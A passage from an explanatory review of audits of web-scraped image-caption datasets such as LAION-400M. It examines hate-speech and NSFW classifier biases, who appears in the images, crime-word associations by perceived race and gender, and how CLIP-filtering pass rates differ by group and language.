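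The other weakness is that a single classifier made all the judgments, and it wasn't designed for alt-text. Pérez, Giudici and Luque (2021) introduced *pysentimiento* as a toolkit for studying opinions on social networks, with models trained on tweets, and added hate-speech detection later. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* traces the hate model to a 2019 contest on detecting hatred of women and immigrants. *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Utilising Frozen Transformer Language Models* (2020) explains that the contest's English data consisted of about 13,000 tweets, 42% of which counted as hateful. Hatred of any other group, such as men, counted as not hateful. The contest entries and baselines did poorly in English, with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, and is at best 100) of 45, against 68 in Spanish.

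Part of the difficulty may be that the labels in the training tweets depend heavily on single words. *Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women* (2020) found that 78% of the training tweets containing "bitch" were labeled hateful, and that differences between the training and test tweets made the task harder. Nobody seems to have measured pysentimiento's own error rate on captions.

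That error rate matters because hateful captions are so rare. If *h* is the true share of hateful captions, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless captions that it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{flagged share} = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Suppose *f* is 0.1%, meaning that the classifier wrongly flags 1 of every 1,000 harmless captions. Even with this low error rate, mistakes would make up about a third of the flags in LAION-400M (0.1 of the 0.298 percentage points) and 29% of those in LAION-2B-en.

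False alarms don't necessarily undermine the comparison between the datasets. If their rate were the same in both, the true increase would be larger than the reported one, since subtracting 0.1 percentage points from each rate leaves 0.198% and 0.244%, a rise of 23%. False alarms could explain the increase only if they were more common in the larger dataset. A rise in *f* from 0.1% to about 0.146% would be enough, and could happen if LAION-2B-en contained a larger share of captions that confuse the classifier, such as those for joke T-shirts or headlines about immigration.

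The audit *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* prints five sample captions, each with at least one score above 0.5. Two are violent or degrading pornography. One is a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which got a hateful score of 0.90. The other two are a joke about a man's trousers and a product title for a shirt that reads "shut up and be a don like nancy". The rate therefore combines very different kinds of caption, though five examples can't show in what proportions. Few people would call the shirt's title hateful, and opinions would differ on the headline.

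The classifier probably also misses some hateful captions, since its training labels covered only women and immigrants. It may overlook hatred of Jews or gay people, for example, which would make 0.3% too low. Birhane and colleagues say they know of no research on how well pysentimiento handles different varieties of English, but they cite a study in which hate-speech classifiers flagged tweets in African-American English substantially more often than other tweets. They ask other researchers to repeat the audit with different tools.

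### A newer count by gender

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* repeats the measurement on the whole dataset instead of a sample. It also uses one program to find the people in the images and another to label their perceived gender. All three hate scores were higher for captions of images showing women than for captions of images showing men.

The researchers used the same classifier, so this is not an independent check. They point out that it specialises in hatred of women, so part of the gap may come from the tool. They also found that many of the captions with high hateful scores are simply sexual. Not all of these are false alarms, since pornographic captions often degrade the women they describe. But a caption can be explicit without being hostile, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

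A second pysentimiento model, which rates sentiment, found positive wording more often in captions of women and negative wording more often in captions of men. The two results are compatible if captions of women contain both more flattery and more pornographic text than captions of men. A model trained on such captions could learn both patterns, and an average sentiment score would hide the pornographic one.

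### What an image filter leaves behind

LAION gave each image in LAION-2B-en a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) and recommended a cutoff of 0.5 for removing the most explicit ones. The program that produced the score used only the image, and LAION reported an accuracy of 96% on 3,000 hand-labelled examples. Birhane and colleagues found that this score correlated only weakly with a score for hateful text (0.227) and even less with one for aggressive text (0.076).

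The weak correlation hides a large difference at the top of the scale. Their paper gives the following shares of captions with a text score above 0.5:

| Text score above 0.5 | Images at or above the cutoff | Images below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 6.25% | 0.24% |
| Targeted | 2.71% | 0.03% |
| Aggressive | 0.22% | 0.00% |

So a caption is about 26 times as likely to count as hateful if its image scores above the cutoff. The overall correlation is still low because nearly 94% of the captions with such images don't count as hateful, and because most pairs score close to zero on both measures.

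Even so, the filter removes only a minority of the hateful text, since few images are over the cutoff. If the overall rate is 0.344%, the shares in the table imply that fewer than 2% of the images are over it, and that about two thirds of the captions flagged as hateful accompany images that LAION's filter rates as safe. In the full dataset of 2.32 billion pairs, that would be more than 5 million captions, subject to the same doubts about false alarms. The researchers read some of these captions and found extremely toxic text, including descriptions of sexual violence against women, beside inoffensive images.

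Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering on both text and images. They also object to fixed cutoffs, because a cutoff treats some amount of hateful or sexual material as acceptable for every use. They would rather have dataset builders publish several kinds of raw scores, so that someone training a generator for children's stories can filter more strictly than someone who wants stock photographs. This would make the judgement about what is appropriate more visible, but each developer would still have to trust the programs that produced the scores.

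### Words for queer people

Removing sexual material can also remove much of what a dataset contains about a group. Díaz, Dev and colleagues at Google (2023) show this in *SoUnD Framework*, which proposes a procedure for examining how datasets represent people. In one example, a developer wants to adapt LAION-400M to train an image generator. The researchers took captions with terms for sexual and gender identities and used a classifier to find the topics that appeared unusually often with each term. Many of the most prominent topics were sexual.

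The pattern extended to "heterosexuality", whose most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". Few people would describe a wedding photograph as showing a heterosexual couple, so a large share of the captions that do mention heterosexuality may come from sites that sort pornography by category. Words such as "gay" or "lesbian" probably appear in a wider range of captions, but many captions for pictures of gay people won't mention that they are gay.

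If developers leave the sexual material in, an image generator may produce explicit images when someone asks for a picture of a lesbian couple. Díaz and colleagues think that would be appropriate for very few uses, and add that people have often published such images without the consent of the sex workers in them. Filtering would remove the unwanted association, but for some identity terms it might also remove nearly half of the captions the model could learn from.

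Díaz and colleagues suggest adding new examples of the affected groups after filtering. Alternatively, developers could keep the sexual captions but tag them, so that a model can learn to recognise such content without producing it as readily. They didn't try either remedy. They call their analysis a "toy example" and don't report how often each term appears or how accurate their classifiers are. The accuracy could matter a great deal, because if the topic classifier had learned to treat "lesbian" as a sexual word, it would label harmless captions as sexual, and a filter based on it would delete them.

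### The audit of LLaVA's training data

The first stage of training for LLaVA, an open chat model that accepts images, uses 558,000 pairs of images and captions. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues, 2025) searched these pairs for toxic content. Toxic-BERT, a classifier trained on online comments, flagged 892 captions (0.16%) with more than 80% confidence. LlavaGuard, a model that applies a written safety policy with nine categories, from hate and nudity to weapons and disasters, flagged 7,600 images. A language model reviewed LlavaGuard's written explanations and confirmed 7,111 of these flags.

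Together, the two lists contain 7,531 distinct pairs, or 1.3% of the dataset, and the researchers removed them all. The totals imply that 472 pairs were on both lists, so 420 of the 892 flagged captions came with images that had passed the image check. As in LAION-2B-en, filtering by image alone would have missed much of the offensive text. Kanjula and colleagues released the cleaned dataset but didn't train a model on it, so their work doesn't test whether removing the pairs changes LLaVA's output. They also left human review of the flagged pairs to future work.

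LLaVA's pretraining captions also may not show what people write on the web, because the captioning model BLIP seems to have generated them. The dataset's files have "blip" in their names, and LLaVA's own notes, copied on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, list the set as "BLIP-Caption". *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) also calls the captions BLIP-generated. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead describes them as web-scraped, and the dataset's Hugging Face page mentions raw captions from an older web dataset called CC-3M. But the mention of CC-3M seems to be left over from the description of an earlier LLaVA dataset, whose name still appears on the page.

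The captions also read as if a machine wrote them. One is "twit, synonym for twit, synonym for twit", and captioning models are prone to such repetition. Others resemble shop listings, such as "alpina sunglasses explorer black matt". This is unsurprising because BLIP learned to write captions partly from web text. *BLIP* (2022) lists 115 million LAION pairs among its training data.

The 892 flagged captions are therefore poor evidence of how often web authors write offensive alt-text. Some are probably false alarms. If the rest are as toxic as the classifier suggests, BLIP generated offensive captions for LLaVA's training data, using language it had learned from its own training captions or copied from text visible in the images.

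## Which people appear with which words

Captions mention gender and race so unevenly that comparing the words used for different groups requires knowing who is in the pictures. A 2023 audit paid workers to label about 19,000 images, and a 2024 audit relied on pronouns in the captions. Machine-made labels for nearly everyone in LAION-400M have existed since 2025.

### Labels by hand

Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had crowdworkers label 35,347 people in 18,889 images from Conceptual Captions, Google's early web-scraped dataset of 3.3 million image-caption pairs. Three workers labeled each person. They judged age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity from the cropped figure alone, so that the surroundings wouldn't influence them, and emotion and activity from the whole image.

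The workers labelled 63.6% of the people as men and 35.1% as women. They labelled 62.5% as White, and no other ethnic group exceeded 10%. White men made up 39% of the people (13,651) and Black women 2% (823). The workers described 43% of the women and 21% of the men as posing, and 5% of the women and 27% of the men as doing sport. Because the pictures show men and women doing different things, their captions would differ even if every writer treated men and women alike.

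Captions differ with the gender and skin tone of the people shown. Garcia and colleagues masked words that give away gender, such as "he", "wife" and "actress", and trained a classifier to guess from the remaining words whether an image showed men or women. Random guessing would be right half the time. They mainly studied captions written by models, but their figures imply that the classifier was right about 73% of the time on the dataset's own captions, and about 62% for lighter and darker skin. The classifier could do this without any prejudiced wording, since words such as "goal" and "dress" would help it. The dataset's captions are alt-text in which Google had replaced names with general terms, such as "actor" for "Harrison Ford".

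Garcia and colleagues conclude that Conceptual Captions is less balanced than COCO, the hand-captioned dataset. The gap between the shares of men and women is 28.5 percentage points, against 23.7 in COCO, and the gap between the shares of people with lighter and darker skin is 64 points, against 52.9. But the ratios are more balanced in Conceptual Captions, which has 1.8 men for every woman and 5.1 lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one, compared with 2.0 and 7.5 in COCO. COCO's gaps are smaller only because more of the people in it are unlabeled. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that scraping the web made the imbalance worse.

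Such labels are more reliable for some attributes than for others. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the workers scored 0.89 for gender, 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.24 for six grades of skin tone. About three quarters of the workers were American, which may have made even the ethnicity labels look more consistent than they would elsewhere.

The sample is also too small for rare words. If one caption in 500 contained a word about crime, 18,889 images would yield about 38 such captions, too few to compare seven ethnic groups.

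### Gender from pronouns

In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several CLIP-type models for stereotypes, then checked whether the training data contained the same ones. They searched the text of LAION-400M, so they did not have to label people. For seven occupations that the models linked strongly to one gender, they counted the pronouns in captions that contained both the occupation and at least one "he" or "she" word.

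| Word | Captions | Female pronouns | Male pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maid | 6,917 | 72.1% | 27.9% |
| Nurse | 18,742 | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| Housekeeper | 787 | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| Assistant | 12,423 | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| Farmer | 11,493 | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| Porter | 2,784 | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| CEO | 11,939 | 25.8% | 74.2% |

The skews mostly run in the expected direction, but the method is crude. A caption about a man thanking the nurse who treated him would count as male. Product titles and search keywords rarely contain pronouns, so they drop out of the count. And since Hamidieh and colleagues picked words for which the models were already biased, the table can't show how common such skews are across occupations. They also found that most pictures captioned "nurse" showed people who looked like women, but they chose those images by hand from the ones with a visible face.

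### Labelling nearly everyone in LAION-400M

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, first released in October 2025, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled people across the whole dataset, partly to test whether its imbalances predict those of models trained on it. LAION distributes links rather than the images themselves, so they used a copy downloaded in September 2022, which had 91% of the original image-caption pairs. An object detector found about 277 million people in this copy. They discarded anyone whose bounding box was less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images, about 29% of the images in the copy.

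For gender, they used three small chat models to label 3 million of the boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 boxes that got the same label from all three models (or from two of the three, for some of the mixed boxes) and used it to label everyone. The classifier matched 95% of the gender labels that Garcia and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers.

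Race was harder to classify. Girrbach and colleagues used seven categories, which they admit are inconsistent because "Black" and "White" refer to skin colour, "Southeast Asian" to geography and "Latino" to ethnicity. To find training examples, they searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, such as "Iraq" or "Arab" for the Middle Eastern group. They kept a person only if all three chat models chose the category that the keyword suggested. In the Black category, 33.5% of candidates passed this test, compared with 2.7% in the Latino category.

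The resulting classifier was right about 87% of the time on images held back from training, but those images were easier than most because they had passed the same test of agreement. A check against human judgements on 648 images is more informative. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier agreed with people at 0.638, and people agreed with each other at 0.654. The classifier therefore matches a person's judgements about as well as another person would. That is good enough for comparing large groups, but neither a person nor the classifier can reliably tell an individual's race from a photograph.

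Averages over millions of people can still be wrong if the errors follow a pattern. The Middle Eastern training examples came from captions that mention Middle Eastern countries and peoples, so the classifier may have learned to rely on headscarves, robes or uniforms. One example in the paper shows a man in a white robe and headscarf at a podium. If the classifier more often leaves people from the region unlabelled when they wear jeans, the labelled group will contain too many scenes of religion and war, and Middle Eastern people will appear more strongly linked to those subjects than they are.

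All the labels record how a person looks to an observer, and the gender labels are binary. Girrbach and colleagues used binary labels because photographs seldom show that someone is non-binary and current models almost never choose that label. They acknowledge that this helps erase non-binary people from datasets. They release the gender and race labels only on request, to researchers who accept terms of use.

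### Who is in the pictures

The classifier labelled 42% of the people as men and 35% as women. The rest were unclear or in boxes that contained both. Men make up about 55% of those with a definite label, compared with 64% in Conceptual Captions. Only 17% of the images show both men and women. This makes it easier for a model to associate words with one gender, because a caption applies to the whole image rather than to a particular person.

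White people made up about 28% of all detections, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the detections had no race label because the program classified the visual cues as insufficient. In testing, it missed White people more often than others, so their true share is probably higher.

The male majority may not hold for every selection of web images. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 104 million images, most of them from LAION and COYO, another web collection. The researchers had a chat model label a sample of about 5 million and found the genders roughly balanced. Their selection may have changed the balance, because they kept only the LAION and COYO images that a program rated as attractive and added synthetic images. They also relied on a single model's labels and didn't compare the people in the images with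 the words in the captions.

The geographical skew is more consistent. Aubin and colleagues found mostly European and North American settings. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) took captions for 20 kinds of things, such as houses, flags and cars, and assigned them to countries. In the English part of Re-LAION, the cleaned re-release of LAION's data, 74% of the captions were assigned to North America or Europe and 4% to Africa. DataComp-1B had almost the same proportions. But 93% of Re-LAION's Hindi captions and 70% of its Japanese captions were assigned to Asia, so the language that dataset builders choose largely determines where in the world the pictures come from.

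A country can also be named in many captions without its people appearing in many of the images. Girrbach and colleagues found that China was the country mentioned most often in LAION-400M, with 1.78 million images. Only 24% of those images showed a person whose gender the classifier could label, compared with 36% for the United States and 38% for India. Captions containing the word "China" may more often be about products, and some may be about porcelain.

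### Crime words

Girrbach and colleagues took the crime-related words from Hamidieh and colleagues' list, expanded them to 63, and collected every image whose caption contained at least one. They dropped images with unclear labels or with people from more than one group. They then calculated how each group's share of these images differed from its usual share:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{group's share of labelled images with crime words}}{\text{group's share of all labelled images}} - 1$$

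Girrbach and colleagues found that the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher among those whose captions contain a crime word than among all labelled people in the dataset (Δ = 2.06). For example, if a group made up 4% of all labelled people, an increase of this size would mean it made up 12.24% of those with a crime word in their captions, a ratio of 3.06.

The same ratio, 1 + Δ, also shows how many times as likely as average a group's pictures are to have a crime word in the caption. Dividing one group's ratio by another's therefore compares the two groups directly, as in the last column here.

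| Perceived group | Relative change | Chance of a crime word, relative to White people |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.9 times |
| Black | +51% | 1.9 times |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.5 times |
| Latino | +19% | 1.5 times |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.4 times |
| East Asian | −22% | the same |
| White | −22% | 1 |

For men, the increase was 57%. This isn't directly comparable with the 206% increase, because men already account for 50% to 55% of the images with a definite gender and could at most double their share. An increase of 57% brings them to roughly 80% or 85% of those with crime words. A picture of men is therefore about four or five times as likely as a picture of women to have a crime word in its caption. By this comparison, the gender gap is at least as large as the gap between Middle Eastern and White people.

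Relative change doesn't show how common the words are. If 0.5% of all captions contained one of them, about 1.5% of the captions for Middle Eastern people would.

The missing race labels do not necessarily distort the last column. If the program overlooks a third of White people regardless of the caption, their share falls in both the numerator and the denominator, and the column stays the same. The column would be wrong only if crime-related pictures made people's race easier to recognise, and more so for some groups than for others. That is conceivable, since police photographs show faces clearly and from the front.

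The tone of the captions follows a similar pattern. Girrbach and colleagues scored them with VADER, a rule-based program that rates how positive or negative a text is, and left out captions with a neutral score. For images of men, 33% of the remaining captions were negative, compared with 21% for women. Among racial groups, the negative share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%. Average scores were slightly positive for every group, from 0.03 for Middle Eastern people to about 0.11 for White and Southeast Asian people. A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a caption is hostile to the person shown, because a factual report of a bombing also contains many negative words.

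### Topics and pointwise mutual information

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for subjects that are typical of each group, without choosing the words in advance. Their measure was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a group i and a topic t occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(i,t) = \log \frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}$$

A score of zero means no association. The fraction inside the logarithm is the group's share within the topic divided by its share overall, so the score is log(1 + Δ). With natural logarithms, the 206% increase for Middle Eastern people would give a score of 1.12, and the 22% decrease for White people would give −0.25. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so doubling a group's share gives 0.69 and halving it gives −0.69.

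The topics came from new descriptions of the images, not from the alt-text. A chat model, InternVL3-8B, described each of the 200 million people, with a red frame drawn around the person to be described. Another program turned the descriptions into vectors. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a few active features, and matched each feature to the closest of 2,392 topic names from two existing lists. They calculated the probabilities in the formula by counting how often each feature was active for each group. The table lists some of the strongest associations for the 14 combinations of gender and race.

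| Perceived group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Basketball, football, assault and injury | Gymnastics, consumer confidence, poverty and hunger |
| East Asian | Anime, video games, martial arts | Anime, Chinese culture, Asian car brands |
| Latino | Bull and horse riding, luxury cars, soccer | Off-road motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
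| South Asian | Kabaddi (a contact sport), cricket, Indian religions | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | Markets, fruit and vegetables, natural medicine |
| White | Men's health, ice hockey, ageing | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Some of these associations are unsurprising, because the race classifier learned from images whose captions named a region. Girrbach and colleagues are more concerned that the dataset as a whole presents the Middle East as a war zone and Southeast Asia as underdeveloped. They see the generic topics for White people, such as flowers and ageing, as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset.

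That last reading may be right, but part of the effect could come from how the scores are calculated. A group that makes up 30% of all descriptions can be at most 3.3 times as common within a topic as it is overall, while a group that makes up 2% can be up to 50 times as common. So the largest group will tend to have low scores and few distinctive topics, whatever the pictures show.

The matching of topics to descriptions is also loose. The strongest single topic for White men is "male impotence", which is hardly visible in a photograph and is probably the nearest available label for descriptions of older men. "Curling" ranks second for Black women, perhaps because the descriptions mention curly hair. The list for Middle Eastern men includes "desserts" as well as "drought", perhaps through confusion with "deserts". The researchers removed "Java (programming language)" from their summary for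 Southeast Asians because it stood for the island. The broad themes are plausible, but an individual topic means little unless one reads the descriptions behind it. Because a model wrote those descriptions, the topics are evidence about what the pictures show, and perhaps about the model, but not about how web authors write.

### Suspects, victims and officers

The crime-word counts do use the original captions, but a crime word in a caption need not refer to the person in the picture. The 63 words include "terrorist", "thug" and "murderer", but also "arrest", "prosecution", "acquittal", "corruption" and "warrant". The caption of a photograph of a detective, a lawyer or an anti-bribery campaigner could match, as could that of an actor who plays an assassin. Girrbach and colleagues removed words that don't clearly refer to crime, such as "insane", but kept "battery", which can also mean a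 phone battery, and "assault", which can refer to a rifle or a military attack. The military meaning could substantially affect the Middle Eastern figure.

A few ambiguous words are unlikely to explain the result for men. In a separate analysis of 59 crime words that each appear at least 100 times in the captions, every word except "felony" was linked to men in both the data and a CLIP model trained on it. Dropping images that show several groups also removes some of the confusion between roles, such as a picture of a White officer with a Black suspect, but a picture of the officer alone would still count.

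The objection is stronger against conclusions about writers than about models. A news agency that uses the word "terrorist" in the caption of a bomb victim's portrait has not insulted the victim. But contrastive training still moves the portrait's representation towards the caption's, so the victim's face contributes to what the model associates with the word.

It is hard to separate what a photo shows from what the caption writer chose to say about it. Girrbach and colleagues note that images of people who look Middle Eastern often show signs of armed conflict. If news sites cover a region mainly when it is at war, negative words will accumulate around its people even if each caption is fair. The choice of what to cover may still reflect the attitudes of editors rather than caption writers.

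The model-written descriptions give a rough idea of how much the pictures contribute. InternVL3-8B, which was instructed to be objective and was not given the alt-text, used crime words in only 0.1% to 0.3% of its descriptions. It used them about twice as often for people labelled Middle Eastern as for White people, and nearly three times as often for men as for women. In the alt-text, the corresponding ratios are 3.9 and roughly four or five. Some of the association therefore seems to come from what is visible, with web authors' words adding to it. The comparison can't show how much each contributes, because the model's descriptions may reflect its own stereotypes and sometimes copy words that appear inside an image.

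Better evidence that caption writers influence which words appear with which people comes from COCO, whose captions describe everyday scenes. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) collected skin colour and gender labels for 28,315 people in the dataset. The hand-written captions contained racial terms, including slurs. Word choice also differed between lighter- and darker-skinned people after the researchers controlled for what the images looked like. COCO's paid writers are not news editors or shopkeepers, so the difference may not be the same size on the web. A similar test on LAION could compare similar-looking arrest photographs and check whether the captions mention the charge equally often for each group.

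## What automatic filters count as a good or safe pair

The captions that auditors have counted in LAION-400M had already passed a filter, which used a CLIP model to reject most of the pairs LAION collected. Other programs score web images for nudity, offensiveness and beauty. People chose or rated the examples used to build each of these programs, so filtering adds their judgements to those of the caption writers.

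### How CLIP-filtering works

CLIP-filtering uses an already trained model to score each image-caption pair by the same similarity measure as contrastive training, then drops every pair below a threshold. LAION fixed its thresholds in advance, at 0.28 for the English pairs in LAION-5B. DataComp instead ranked the pairs in CommonPool and kept the top 30%. The resulting cutoff was 0.281 with one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, almost the same as LAION's, and 0.243 with a larger model. The lower cutoff isn't more lenient, because both keep the same share of pairs. A score therefore means little without the name of the model that produced it.

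The case for filtering is strong, because a model can't learn what a picture shows from an unrelated caption. CLIP-filtering was also part of the method that did best in DataComp's own tests, and Schuhmann and colleagues report that CLIP models trained on LAION-400M matched or came close to OpenAI's. But as Hong and colleagues point out, such tests mostly measure how well a model recognises objects and retrieves images. A filter could remove most captions about a small group of people without lowering the scores.

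A low similarity score also has several possible causes. The caption may be wrong, it may be right but in a language the model barely learned, or it may state something true that the picture doesn't show, such as a person's name or religion. The filter discards the pair in each case.

### Whose pairs pass

Hong and colleagues ran DataComp's procedure on the small version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million pairs. They used the larger CLIP model and the 0.243 threshold, which kept 3.84 million pairs. They then compared pass rates, the percentage of each group's pairs that the filter kept. CommonPool doesn't record who is in the pictures, so they inferred the groups from caption words, faces and web addresses.

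Captions with the words "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed much less often than captions with other identity terms. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. Hong and colleagues left "black" and "white" out of the comparison after finding that these words mostly described clothes.

For faces, they passed 100,000 images through Amazon's Rekognition service and kept about 11,000 in which it detected exactly one face. They labelled gender in two ways. One was Rekognition's own guess. The other compared each face's CLIP vector with those of 597 people in the Chicago Face Database, who had stated their own gender and race. Hong and colleagues kept a gender label only if the seven most similar database photographs all had the same one. This left 5,514 faces:

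| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before CLIP-filtering | 2,444 | 3,070 | 44.3% |
| After CLIP-filtering | 608 | 847 | 41.8% |
| Pass rate | 24.9% | 27.6% | |

In general, the ratio of women to men after filtering is

$$\frac{W_{\text{after}}}{M_{\text{after}}} = \frac{W_{\text{before}}}{M_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{pass rate of } W}{\text{pass rate of } M}$$

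Here the last factor is 0.90, so the filter lowers the ratio of women to men by about a tenth. These counts alone are modest evidence, since with samples of this size the 95% confidence interval for the 2.7 percentage point gap is roughly 0.4 to 5 points. Rekognition's labels cover about twice as many faces and give a gap of 3.8 points. By those labels, the dataset had 42% more male than female faces before filtering and 64% more afterwards. The two methods agree on the direction of the gap, though they share many pictures.

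Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this pattern, in which a group that is already less common in the raw data also loses a larger share of its pairs. They also found it when comparing gender across age groups. Among faces that Rekognition estimated to be under 20, female faces were more common than male ones and passed the filter more often, but above 20 they were less common and passed less often.

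Race doesn't fit the pattern, because the most common group didn't pass most often. Faces labelled White made up 66.8% of the sample but passed less often than faces labelled Latino or Black. Black-labelled faces passed most often (35% for men and 29% for women) and Asian-labelled faces least often.

Language may explain part of this. Websites in Chinese, Japanese or Korean probably show more Asian people, and captions in non-Western languages passed less often. Caption writers also seem to mention skin colour more often for black people than for white people, which gives CLIP another visible detail to match. Both explanations are guesses, and the race labels are uncertain. The labels come from CLIP's vectors, and in a test on 160 faces from the database they were right 90.6% of the time overall but only 65% for Latina women.

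### Language, region and website

The clearest gap is between English and other languages. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed. The overall pass rate was 30%, so only about 20% of the other captions can have passed, and filtering raises the English share to about 57%. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese came next. The gap is expected because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, and it hardly shows that captions in other languages are worse.

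Hong and colleagues extend the criticism to the multilingual part of LAION-5B, which they say was filtered with a CLIP model trained on English. This seems to be a mistake, because Schuhmann and colleagues used a separate multilingual version of CLIP for those captions. LAION-5B may still have gaps between languages, but CommonPool's figures don't show how large they are.

Country domains from outside the West also had lower pass rates, as did news sites from outside the United States and Britain. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, these gaps shrank and some non-Western regions did well. Language therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the regional difference.

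Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. CLIP gives high scores to literal captions like theirs. The same preference probably helps captions with the word "woman". If so, the filtered data has a larger share of captions that state a person's sex, age or mood than the web does.

Hong and colleagues also found words whose pass rate depended on the gender mentioned beside them. "Queen", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often in captions about women, while "technology", "career" and "person" passed more often in captions about men. They interpret this as a sign that the filter is more likely to keep stereotypical pairs. Some of the words suggest stereotypes, but the list for men also includes "Texas" and "comfortable". The researchers picked the words with the widest gaps, so a few may be there by chance or because of a single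 large website.

### Is a lower pass rate an error?

Unequal pass rates don't prove that the filter makes more mistakes about some groups. Suppose half of the captions with the word "lesbian" are keyword lists from pornographic sites, and these lists describe the pictures poorly. A perfect filter would then reject a larger share of them than of captions with the word "Christian", if those captions describe their pictures better. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups' pictures may come from websites with better alt-text, and that their audit can't show whether identity itself affects what the filter rejects.

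Some rejections are also likely to be mistakes, because most photographs of gay people contain nothing that shows they are gay. When a truthful caption mentions it, CLIP can't match that word to anything visible and may give the pair a lower score. Hong and colleagues didn't have people check whether the captions fit the pictures in a sample of rejected pairs from each group, so their study doesn't show how often this happens. Whatever the cause, filtering leaves fewer such captions in the training data.

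### What a nudity filter calls unsafe

Safety filtering is a different task from CLIP-filtering, since a pornographic picture may have an accurate caption. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three programs that developers have used to screen datasets or generated images. "Not safe for work" can cover violence and other offensive material as well as sex, but each program applies a narrower definition.

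The oldest of the three is a network that sorts images into "porn", "hentai" (pornographic drawings), "sexy", "neutral" and "drawings". It counts an image as unsafe if the "porn" score exceeds 0.7, so a "sexy" picture can pass. The second is LAION's own classifier, which produced the safety scores for LAION-5B. Its developers trained it on about 242,000 images from that dataset but haven't specified how they chose them. The third is the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which compares an image's CLIP vector with the vectors of 17 unsafe concepts and blacks out the image if any of them is too close. The developers haven't revealed the concepts.

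Other companies' tools also use LAION's classifier. NVIDIA's data-curation software, for example, includes it as a ready-made component for finding sexually explicit material, according to the documentation page *image.classifiers.nsfw*. Such material is only a small part of what people might want to remove. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test collection of 10,000 real and AI-generated images, distinguishes 11 categories of unsafe content. Its developers had to work out which categories each classifier was meant to cover before they could compare the classifiers.

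### Women's faces as a warning sign

Leu and colleagues ran the three programs on images from Conceptual Captions and COCO, keeping only images in which all the people had the same perceived gender. They treated all of these images as safe, so they counted every flag as a false alarm.

| Share of images flagged | Women, Conceptual Captions | Men, Conceptual Captions | Women, COCO | Men, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
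| Five-category network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

An audit found that LAION's classifier flagged nearly one in five pictures of women in Conceptual Captions, 28 times the share for pictures of men. It flagged only one of the 11,685 pictures without people. The audit used a cutoff of 0.7, and the classifier would flag at least as many pictures at LAION's recommended cutoff of 0.5.

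Some of these flags may be defensible. Garcia's earlier labels for Conceptual Captions show women posing twice as often as men, and Leu and colleagues mention that some of the flagged images have a more sexual tone. Someone with a strict idea of what suits an office might also flag a swimwear advertisement. But most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera.

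Leu and colleagues also covered random regions of each image and measured how the score changed, to find which parts affected it. For LAION's classifier, it was usually the face, particularly a woman's. In one picture, a man with far more bare skin stood beside a woman, and her face still contributed most to the score. A likely explanation is that pornography shows women's faces much more often than men's, so the classifier learned to treat them as evidence of pornography. The few men it flagged often looked feminine or gender-nonconforming.

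The safety checker mistakenly flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, which suggests that some of its secret concepts are sexual. It also flagged 9% of the images of children. Many of the children flagged across the three programs were babies without clothes or in nappies.

All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. For LAION's classifier on Conceptual Captions, the rates were 8.4% and 1.9%. Leu and colleagues advise caution because they had about eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people. They also examined each attribute separately, so a different mix of men and women in the two groups could explain part of the gap.

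Deleting everything that LAION's classifier flagged would reduce women's share of the Conceptual Captions images in the gender comparison from 36.3% to about 31.9%. This drop is larger than the one Hong and colleagues found for CLIP-filtering, although the two samples differ.

### Art, queer content and what gets through

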